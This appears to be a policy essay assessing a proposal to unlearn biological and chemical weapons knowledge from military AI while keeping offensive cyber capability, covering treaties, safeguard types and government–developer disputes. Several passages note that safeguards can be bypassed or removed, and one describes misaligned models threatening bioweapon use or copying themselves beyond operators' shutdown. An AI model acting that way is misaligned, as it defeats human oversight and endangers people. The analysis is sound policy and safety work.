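# Removing Biological and Chemical Weapons Knowledge from Military AI While Keeping Offensive Cyber Capability

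## The proposal and the argument behind it

Selective removal means taking one domain of knowledge out of an AI model while keeping another. One proposal would apply it to the models that armed forces use, removing what they have learned about biological and chemical weapons and lifting the restrictions on what they can do in cybersecurity. The choice of domains follows international law. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons. Many states, however, pursue offensive cyber operations, in which they enter, disrupt or damage another party's computer systems, and no treaty bars them from doing so.

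In 2025, for example, the United States Department of Defense made agreements with four developers of advanced AI models, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, for military prototypes. OpenAI's was worth up to $200 million over two years. The Intercept later obtained a contract document in which the department sought models with "minimal refusal rates", and reported on it in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase, and the department says that no active contract contains it. The phrase applies to all subjects alike, but a defence ministry that adopts a commercial model has to decide subject by subject what the model should refuse.

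Some of the choices are easy. The consumer version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, declines to rank targets for drone strikes, and an air force that wants help planning strikes will want that limit removed. In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025), a former US deputy assistant secretary of defence for cyber policy argued that a guardrail that discourages users from killing people does not fit military work, but that removing every guardrail without a suitable replacement could have severe consequences. The ministry's harder choices concern software flaws, pathogens and toxic chemicals, all of which commercial models restrict.

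Developers already offer models whose limits differ by domain. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 passes certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic deploys it in collaboration with the US government. TechSpot reported that both run on the same underlying model. Han Heloir Yan's blog post *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that Mythos 5 lifts the cyber limits and keeps the rest, while a programme for biologists does the reverse. In August 2026 OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol with looser cyber limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted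 new model* (2026).

A model version's capability profile is the list of domains switched on in it. Under the proposal, a military version would have cyber switched on and biological and chemical weapons switched off. The important difference from Mythos 5 is that knowledge of these weapons would be removed, not just the model's readiness to share it.

### How a language model comes to hold knowledge

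A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how knowledge gets into the weights without anyone writing it in by hand.

Developers first collect and clean large amounts of text and other data, much of it from the internet. At this stage they can leave out documents on a subject so that the model never learns it, which is called data filtering. During the next stage, pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, mostly trying to predict the next word, and an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly each time it is wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns grammar, history, organic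 chemistry and programming syntax in the same process, because all of them help it predict text.

A trained network has no separate chemistry file that an engineer could delete. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, explains that a network's behaviour emerges from as many as trillions of learned numbers acting together, so engineers cannot inspect it as they would ordinary code.

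After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning can add knowledge. For instance, a developer might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images to improve its grasp of radiology. Fine-tuning can also shape the model's behaviour. Human raters score its answers, and the training then favours the kind of answer they scored highly. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but fine-tuning can be very cheap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one of its models on the outputs of another for about $10,000. At that price, even an armed force that would never pretrain its own model can easily afford to fine-tune an existing one.

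Last, the developer builds the model into a product with other components, such as a chat window, web access, database connections, and filters. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a product built around several models.

Weapons knowledge is whatever a model has learned that would help someone make or use a weapon. Models learn it during pretraining along with everything else, and much of it is dual-use, serving both harmful and legitimate ends. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and adds that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses programming as its example. Strong coding ability is very valuable to ordinary customers but could also serve offensive cyber operations,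 so a developer who withholds it gives up something they pay for.

### Not knowing, refusing, blocking and forbidding

Suppose a reading club gives its members a chatbot and does not want it to reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel. The club could prevent this in four ways. Discussions of AI safeguards often conflate them because they look much alike from the outside.

The model may not contain the novel's ending. Its developer either left the novel out of the training data, along with every review and summary that gives away the ending, or removed the ending from the trained model afterwards, which is called unlearning. A member who asks gets a guess, and rewording the question won't improve it. But the model might still work out the murderer if someone pastes in the earlier chapters, and it will certainly have the answer if someone pastes in the last one.

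Refusal training, a kind of fine-tuning, teaches a model to decline certain requests that it could answer. Developers can make a model refuse more or less often without changing the model's knowledge. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, for example, advertises versions that "refuse less" when they deal with classified material. Attackers can also overcome refusals by trying repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers who have ten attempts still get past models' safeguards about half the time.

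It can be hard to tell from a conversation whether a model lacks information or is declining to give it. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) describes a test that distinguishes the two. In the reading club example, the club would first try to remove the endings of a hundred unrelated novels from the model. It would then train the model on fifty of those endings and ask about the other fifty. Learning how one novel ends gives no clue to how another does, so if the model answers correctly about the remaining fifty, those endings were still in its weights.

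Blocking relies on a classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and stops those on a forbidden subject. The reading club's chatbot may still be able to produce the ending, but the classifier stops the reply before anyone sees it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Mythos 5 scores far higher on the skills needed to exploit software flaws. Blocking leaves the model's abilities intact, so whoever runs the product can restore full access by switching the classifier off.

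Finally, the club may rely only on a rule. The chatbot names the murderer to anyone who asks, but members have signed a promise not to ask. Contracts between AI developers and governments contain similar promises. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* set out exceptions to the company's usage policy that let selected agencies use its models for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. The prohibitions on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations stayed in force, but they bind the customer and don't change the model.

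Military contracts combine these methods, and the companies disagree about which to rely on. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its technical safeguards, including classifiers, and criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies. The title uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. According to 9to5Google, Google's agreement with the department requires the company to help adjust its "AI safety settings and filters" at the government's request.

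The proposal would remove knowledge of biological and chemical weapons from the model because the customer is a state, which could undo other limits. A state can rewrite its contracts and may well run the model on its own machines. Someone who controls the system can remove a classifier, and someone who controls the weights can train refusals away. To undo the removal of knowledge, however, someone has to supply what the model is missing.

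### Why a state might keep one limit and drop another

A government in an arms race has a reason to discard any safeguard that slows it down. In AI safety, the alignment tax, or safety tax, is what a developer gives up by building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. The reference entry *Alignment tax* summarises the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between persuading people to accept the tax and reducing it. Selective removal is an attempt to reduce it, since a state would adopt only the safeguards that are supposed to put it at almost no disadvantage.

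Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out how such a tax affects a race. In their mathematical model each competitor buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A competitor's chance of winning is its own performance as a share of everybody's. Its safety determines the odds that it causes no disaster, and a disaster hurts all competitors, the winner included. The two are connected by the equation

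s = A · x^α · p^(−θ)

Here s is safety, x is the computing power used for safety, p is performance, and A and α describe how productive that computing power is. The size of the tax depends on θ. When θ is 1, a competitor that doubles its performance gets half as much safety from the same computing power. When θ is 0, extra performance doesn't reduce its safety.

Jensen and colleagues then computed how much each competitor would spend on safety, given what the others spend. Competitors cut corners on safety when the trade-off is steep and they are closely matched, but they keep safety high when there is little or no trade-off, even in a close race.

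Their model treats safety as a single quantity, while the proposal assumes that a state can weigh it domain by domain, with a separate tax on each. Their passing example of a self-driving car is closer to the proposal. A carmaker can allow self-driving only on highways or also on city streets, and the wider permission makes the same level of safety more expensive. For a military, giving up offensive cyber operations would be like limiting the car to highways, because it would lose a use it wants. Giving up knowledge of banned weapons would rule out only uses it had no plans for, if the proposal is right about what militaries want.

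Other work supports the general picture of a race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, modelled states competing to field a powerful and dangerous military technology, and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the probability of victory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race. Participants took their opponent's previous behaviour into account, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The experiment did not study defence ministries, but the US Defense Department stated a similar preference in its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

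A safeguard that stays in place because the military gives up nothing for it could still do some good, for example by limiting misuse. A malicious insider, or a thief who copied the weights, would get a model that is little help with a banned weapon. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) similarly suggests keeping two versions of a model, with and without a body of knowledge, and giving the more knowledgeable one to trusted users such as medical researchers. Under the military proposal, by contrast, a customer with high security clearance receives the version that knows less.

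The other benefit concerns misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers and operators did not intend. Roger argues that such a model would find it hard to threaten people with biological weapons if it knew nothing about biology. His list of things to remove includes virology and known classes of software vulnerability, with an exception for AIs that work on cybersecurity. The military proposal extends that exception from defence to attack. CNAS is especially worried about misalignment in models used by national security agencies, because these agencies are the most likely users of models with the most advanced offensive cyber capabilities. A model with such skills might copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer shut it down.

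### The five premises

The proposal's conclusion is that a state in an arms race could accept removing banned-weapons knowledge from its military AI, and that doing so would be worthwhile even though the AI would keep its offensive cyber capability. This conclusion rests on five premises.

1. The law treats the domains differently. States have renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty and have made no comparable promise about offensive cyber operations. Removal would therefore take from a state only the means to do what it has already undertaken not to do.

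2. A state loses little it wants by lacking banned-weapons knowledge. What a state wants includes defence, so the premise has to hold for the people who detect an attack or treat its victims as well as for weapons designers. It also has to hold for a government that suspects its rivals of cheating.

3. A state loses much by lacking cyber capability. This is why the proposal gives way on cyber. If a developer insisted on removing both domains, a state that felt itself in a race would look for another model, or build one, and the limits on biology and chemistry would go along with the limits on hacking.

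4. The two can be separated in a model. Barez and colleagues include both halves of this in their definition of unlearning for AI safety: the model must no longer have the unwanted knowledge, and its performance on unrelated tasks must not suffer. For a military model, the performance that must not suffer includes finding flaws in software, writing code and planning long operations.

5. The separation survives the state's own changes and uses. An armed force will fine-tune the model on its own data, connect it to classified databases, and hand it documents that the developer has never seen. Any of these could bring back what the developer took out. When further training does so, researchers speak of relearning. Roger adds that removal cannot keep a model from learning a subject out of material that a user puts in front of it, or from rediscovering it by reasoning. For the premise to be true,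 the model must still be of little use for making a banned weapon after all of this, even when somebody inside the state is trying to use it for that.

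## What the treaties ban and what the law leaves open

The proposal bases its dividing line on international law, so a developer following it would need to know exactly what states have given up. The most important treaties are the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Each bans a category of weapon outright but allows nearly all of the science behind it.

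### The ban on biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. The BWC, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, banned making and storing biological weapons too. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, calls the treaty the first multilateral one to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

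In Article I, each member promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents, such as bacteria and viruses, or toxins if their type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccination does.) The promise also covers weapons, delivery systems and other equipment designed to spread such agents or toxins in war or for other hostile purposes.

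Article I doesn't mention use, but at a review conference in 1996, members reaffirmed that using biological agents for anything other than peaceful purposes is effectively a violation of it. The treaty has only 15 articles, and members have filled in much of its meaning at such conferences.

Three more articles affect what a state may do with an AI model. Article III forbids members to help anyone else acquire biological weapons, and Article IV obliges them to prohibit and prevent such weapons on their own territory. But Article X encourages the spread of biological knowledge, calling for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses. States still disagree about how far Article X goes. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, describes talks in August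 2026 at which some states pressed for easier access to materials and expertise while others defended their right to restrict transfers. Members then had five negotiating days left before they must report to a review conference in 2027.

### The ban on chemical weapons

The CWC opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. Under Article I, members may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. They may not make military preparations to use them or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. They must destroy any chemical weapons they have and any plants for producing them. They may not use riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare.

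Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons to include toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. The definition also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with them. Under the treaty, a chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

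The CWC permits four groups of purposes:

- peaceful ones, including industry, agriculture, medicine and research;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that don't rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The BWC permits disease prevention, protection and other peaceful purposes, but has no clause for law enforcement or for military uses beyond protection. Both treaties cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

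### How a purpose makes a weapon

Under both treaties, whether an agent or chemical is a banned weapon depends on the purpose someone holds it for. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

Chlorine is toxic, so a warehouse full of it meets the first part of the CWC's definition of a chemical weapon. Whether it is one then depends on what the owner intends to do with it and whether the quantity fits that purpose. A water company that uses chlorine to disinfect drinking water has a peaceful purpose. A few weeks' supply for the town fits that purpose, but a hundred years' supply does not. If an army takes some of the same chlorine to fill artillery shells, that chlorine is a chemical weapon. The shells are chemical weapons too, even when empty, because they are designed to release poison, and the definition has no peaceful-purpose exception for such munitions.

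Such a rule has the advantage of covering substances that nobody had thought of when diplomats wrote the treaty. The CWC's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what members must declare and what inspectors may check, but they don't define what a chemical weapon is. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer and his daughter with a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which was a chemical weapon under the treaty even though it was then on none of the schedules. Members later added agents from this family to Schedule 1, the strictest list, in a change that took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the official edition of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

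Both treaties ban physical things and certain acts involving them, but not knowledge as such. A toxicology textbook is not a chemical weapon, and neither is a chemist's training. Article I of the BWC does not list research among the acts it forbids, and the CWC names research as a permitted purpose. On the same reading, owning an AI model that can explain how a nerve agent affects the body is as lawful as owning the textbook.

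Using the knowledge can still break the law. Officials who used a model to work out how to build a biological weapon would be developing one, and a government that gave the model to another country's weapons programme to help it would be assisting that programme. A government could reasonably argue that removing weapons knowledge from its models is one way to meet its duty under Article IV to prevent such weapons. But the article lets each state choose its own measures, so no member has to remove the knowledge.

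### The limits on Schedule 1 chemicals

The CWC comes closest to banning substances outright in Schedule 1, which lists mostly nerve and blister agents with few peaceful uses. But some Schedule 1 substances do have peaceful uses. For example, laboratories need small amounts of saxitoxin to test shellfish for poison, and members have relaxed a notification rule so that laboratories can receive tiny quantities quickly.

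The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the treaty's detailed limits. A member may use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. It may have no more than one tonne of them in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Production normally takes place in a single small facility that the state declares and inspectors visit. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and other sites may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medical purposes.

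Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year don't have to declare their work if it is for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. This exemption doesn't cover protective work, probably because a defence programme has much the same staff, equipment and chemicals as a weapons programme would, so other states want to know about even small amounts.

The annex covers knowledge in one place. A state that runs a single small-scale facility has to report to the OPCW each year which methods it used to make the chemicals, but the annex sets no limit on who in the country may know those methods.

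### States outside the treaties, and how members can leave

Almost every country has joined both treaties. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) counts 189 members of the BWC, while SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190. OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) counts 193 members of the CWC as of August 2025. Ten states belong to only one of the treaties or to neither.

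| State | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| Israel | Not signed | Signed, not ratified |
| Haiti, Somalia, Syria | Signed, not ratified | Member |
| Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea | Not signed | Member |
| North Korea, South Sudan | Member | Not signed |

Egypt and Israel are the only states outside both treaties. The first premise is weaker for their armed forces than for any others, but it still has some basis. Both states are parties to the Geneva Protocol, and the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the ban on using biological and chemical weapons part of customary law, which binds states even if they haven't signed a treaty. UN Security Council resolution 1540, of 2004, also requires every state to outlaw the making and use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state groups, but it doesn't require states to give up such weapons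 themselves.

Both treaties also let a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice under the BWC or 90 days' under the CWC, and explain its decision to the other members and the Security Council.

No state has left either treaty after joining. Arms Control Law's *Palestine* (2018) describes the nearest case. Palestine applied to join the CWC at the end of 2017, withdrew its application in early January, before membership began, and joined later in 2018. The same post calls withdrawals from disarmament and arms control treaties extremely rare, and mentions North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withdrawals have since become less rare. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel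 mines, because they feared a Russian attack. The comparison is limited, since mines are much more useful than biological weapons to an army that expects an invasion, but it does show that a state under threat may leave a treaty it joined in safer times.

### How national law carries out the bans

A treaty binds governments, which usually have to pass a law to apply it to scientists, companies or soldiers. The UNODA toolkit says that every BWC member needs such a law because the treaty doesn't apply automatically.

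The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), 18 U.S.C. 175, makes it a crime to develop, produce or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly to help a foreign state or any organisation do so. The maximum penalty is life in prison. In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose doesn't reasonably justify. For this offence, prosecutors don't have to show that the person planned to make a weapon.

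Both offences exempt prevention, protection and what the statute calls "bona fide research", a phrase that is not in the BWC. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons*, a guide for members of Congress, describes this as an exemption from the general ban. When Congress passed the original act in 1990, it added a statement that the act was not meant to restrict peaceful research.

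U.S. law (18 U.S.C. 229) forbids anyone to develop, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to help someone else do so. If a person dies as a result, the penalty is death or life imprisonment. Government agencies and their authorised staff, including soldiers, may hold or transfer chemical weapons, but only while the weapons await destruction. An American officer who set out to develop a new one would therefore be committing a federal crime. This is good evidence for the first premise, at least in the United States, whose defence ministry buys the most from the leading AI developers.

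The same chapter of the U.S. Code permits roughly the purposes that the CWC permits, including law enforcement. A separate section on self-defence devices allows people to carry pepper spray. The definition is otherwise so broad that the Supreme Court limited its reach in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Federal prosecutors had charged a woman under section 229 for spreading irritating chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them, and the victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The court decided that Congress hadn't meant the law to cover such a local crime.

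India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* adopts the treaty's definition of chemical weapons, including the exception for permitted purposes, and applies to Indian citizens abroad.

American law also uses lists. 18 U.S.C. 175b makes it a crime to possess certain especially dangerous pathogens and toxins without registering, whatever the owner wants them for. This rule restricts access to samples but not to information about them. The federal law that comes closest to banning weapons knowledge, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction or to distribute information about how to make one. It applies only if the person sharing the information intends it to serve a federal crime of violence, or knows that the particular recipient intends to use it for one. A professor with no such intent or knowledge may teach the same facts to medical students.

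### What binds states in cyberspace

Article I has no equivalent for offensive cyber operations. No treaty forbids states to develop, keep or use tools for breaking into another country's computers, and several states openly run military units for this purpose, such as US Cyber Command and Britain's National Cyber Force. Russia has long called for a new treaty on the subject, but the United States and its allies have mostly replied that existing law is enough.

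Existing law does limit cyber operations. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against other states, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Most governments that have published a view on cyber operations judge them by their effects. If a hacker opened a dam's gates and drowned people downstream, that would be a use of force, just as bombing the dam would be. Copying a foreign ministry's emails would not be a use of force, and international law has no general ban on espionage.

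Many operations fall between these two. States may not coerce one another in matters that each is entitled to decide for itself, so tampering with the vote count in a foreign election is unlawful even if nobody gets hurt. Governments disagree about less harmful intrusions. France holds that an unauthorised intrusion into its systems can violate its sovereignty, while the United Kingdom has said there is no separate rule of sovereignty that cyber operations could violate. The legality of much everyday state hacking depends on which view is correct.

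During an armed conflict, the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations as it does to missiles. Forces may attack only military objectives. They must take precautions to spare civilians, and they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Some basic points are unsettled here too, such as whether wiping a civilian database counts as an attack if it damages no equipment.

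UN members have added a set of voluntary norms, which remain legally non-binding. In 2015 a group of government experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 norms for peacetime. For example, states should not breach their legal obligations by damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public, and they should not attack another country's computer emergency teams. They should also try to stop malicious hacking tools from spreading. This last norm is relevant to an AI model with its cyber limits lifted, because a copy of its weights could well be such a tool if malicious users obtained it. The UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms, and two UN groups reaffirmed them in 2021. A further working group, open to all members, ended in July 2025 with an agreement to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was to begin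 in 2026.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, obliges members to make acts such as unauthorised access to computers an offence in their own law, and to help one another collect electronic evidence. It contains no promise by governments to stop hacking one another. An intelligence officer who hacks a foreign network on orders usually has authority under his own country's law, so his government has no offence to prosecute. The country he hacked may treat the same act as a crime, and the convention may help it pursue him. The United States has charged Russian and Chinese officers with computer crimes, though they are unlikely ever to stand trial.

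### Four hard cases

The treaties are easy to apply to a bomb full of anthrax, but much harder to apply to the work that defence ministries, hospitals and police forces do.

A vaccine laboratory might study how a virus changes over time, because some changes let the virus escape the immunity that a vaccine gives. Manufacturers need this knowledge to keep influenza vaccines up to date, and someone who wanted to make a vaccine useless would need much of it too. The BWC permits the laboratory's work as long as its purpose is prevention and the types and quantities of virus fit that purpose, but the same experiment would violate the treaty if it were done to develop a weapon. A language model without this knowledge could not help the laboratory or the attacker with this work.

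The problem is harder in protective research on nerve agents, which have almost no use except as weapons. Armies need some of the agent to test whether their masks keep it out and their antidotes work, and their chemists have to understand how it poisons people so that casualties can be treated. The CWC allows this work, subject to inspection and limits on quantity, even though it involves the chemicals the treaty controls most strictly.

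The CWC allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. The United States maintains, under an executive order of 1975, that its forces may use riot control agents in some defensive situations, such as a riot by prisoners of war. Stronger chemicals that act on the brain have caused more serious disputes. In 2002 Russian forces pumped one into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from its effects. Russia regarded this as law enforcement. In 2021 the members of the CWC voted, over Russia's opposition, that spraying such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with the law enforcement purposes the treaty permits. Related drugs are standard anaesthetics, and every military hospital needs staff who know how to use them. So a developer who removed "chemical weapons knowledge" from a military model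 would have to decide whether that includes knowledge of anaesthesia.

The fourth case concerns cyber capability, which the proposal keeps. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, which the United States and Britain attributed to North Korea, disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. It spread using a hacking tool from the US National Security Agency. In an armed conflict, a deliberate cyber attack on a hospital would normally be a war crime, because medical facilities have special protection. They lose it only if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy outside their medical role, and then normally only after a warning. In peacetime, such an attack could amount to unlawful intervention or, if patients died, a use of force. The skills needed to get into a hospital's network are largely the same as those needed to get into an enemy air defence network, which is a legitimate target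 in war. A model with its cyber capability switched on could therefore assist with both the lawful operation and the unlawful one.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons fit the proposal badly, because whether they are lawful depends on who has them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They may keep their weapons for now, though they have promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members have promised not to acquire any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so the treaty doesn't bind them. A newer treaty, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons completely, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it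 could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

A developer that removed whatever the law bans would therefore have to build different models for different customers. The American version could keep its knowledge of nuclear weapons, but the German version could not. The developer would also have to be careful about selling the American version to Germany, since the United States has promised not to help any non-nuclear state make nuclear weapons. Biological and chemical weapons don't raise this problem, because the treaties on them hold every member to the same rules.

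Nuclear weapons are the one field in which American law controls knowledge by subject. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data on their design, manufacture or use is secret from the moment anyone produces it, whatever the purpose, unless the government declassifies it. A developer who looked in the law for a subject to remove would find this the clearest one, but the United States lawfully has nuclear weapons. It has renounced biological and chemical weapons, yet no equivalent rule covers either subject as a whole.

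### How far the law can guide removal

The first premise is right that nearly all states have renounced biological and chemical weapons and that none has renounced offensive cyber operations in general. But it wrongly infers that removing weapons knowledge from military AI would take from a state only the means to do what it has promised not to do. The treaties ban certain purposes rather than the knowledge itself, and the same facts can serve a banned or a permitted purpose, depending on what the person asking intends.

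Of the four ways to limit a model, a rule about use follows the law most closely. A contract can forbid an armed force to use a model to develop a chemical weapon but allow it to use the same model to develop an antidote. Removing knowledge from the model can't make that distinction, because it takes away knowledge that both projects use.

Some knowledge comes close to having only one purpose. Both treaties ban munitions and delivery equipment designed to spread poison or disease, even for peaceful ends. Information about how to build them is the best candidate for removal on legal grounds, although a defender may need it to recognise what an enemy has built. The legal case is weaker for removing knowledge of particular agents' properties, and weaker still for removing virology as a whole, as Roger's list does. The BWC's members have agreed to share much of that knowledge. A developer may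 have good safety reasons for removing it, but has to judge for itself how much each subject would help a weapon-maker and how much its loss would harm everybody else.

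## Which restrictions governments have asked developers to lift

The third premise is that a state loses much by lacking cyber capability and would switch models rather than go without it. If that is right, we would expect governments to press developers to lift cyber restrictions, and developers who want their business to agree. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department brought contract terms and private emails into court.

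### How Anthropic dropped its cyber limit

When Anthropic first made exceptions for government customers, in 2024, it kept its bans on weapons design and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, Anthropic's category for models it judged too weak to give real help with weapons of mass destruction.

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US agencies that do classified work. It said that feedback from those agencies had shaped the models. They refuse less often when handling classified material and are better at interpreting cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis. Anthropic didn't mention any change to the limits on hacking, biology or chemistry in the announcement.

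By January 2026, the limit on hacking no longer applied to the Defense Department. Anthropic's usage policy for the department then permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also listed cyber operations among the department's existing uses of Claude in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

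In the account of the facts, the judge doesn't date this change or say who asked for it, so the account isn't direct proof of government pressure. But Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) tightened the same limit for everybody else by adding a section to the general policy that prohibits breaking into computers, networks and infrastructure. A company known for its caution probably would not have allowed its military customer something it was forbidding the public if that customer had cared little about it.

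The court order also shows that few of the commercial safeguards remained in Claude Gov. The commercial version of Claude is protected by its training, by safeguards that can detect a harmful request and step in, and by the usage policy. In Claude Gov, the detection system records a risk score for each request but can't stop an answer, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is a contract that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a second lawsuit, the company can influence how its models work for the department only before the department deploys them.

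The lack of a classifier matters for biological and chemical weapons as much as for hacking. Without one, the only safeguards against a Claude Gov user obtaining whatever the model knows about nerve agents are the model's refusals and a written promise. Removing the knowledge would be a much larger step than any safeguard the department is known to have accepted.

### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

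In September 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the department wanted four leading developers to accept this standard, even for weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations.

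Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks its targets with no human involved. Amodei argued that AI could assemble scattered records of people's movements and web browsing, which the government can legally buy, into a complete picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for defence, but said current models were too unreliable for them. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but the department had not accepted.

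Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, the department would either designate it a "supply chain risk", barring it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the department was treating Claude as both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Both gave the military up to six months to phase Claude out. On 4 March the department's chief negotiator was still writing to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

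Axios reported in mid-February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users when doing unclassified work with the department. An official claimed that one of the three had also accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified work, and that the other two were showing more flexibility than Anthropic. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its published terms allow all lawful purposes but leave OpenAI in charge of its classifiers. Amodei described this arrangement to his staff as "safety theater". Google, by contrast, later agreed to help adjust its filters on request.

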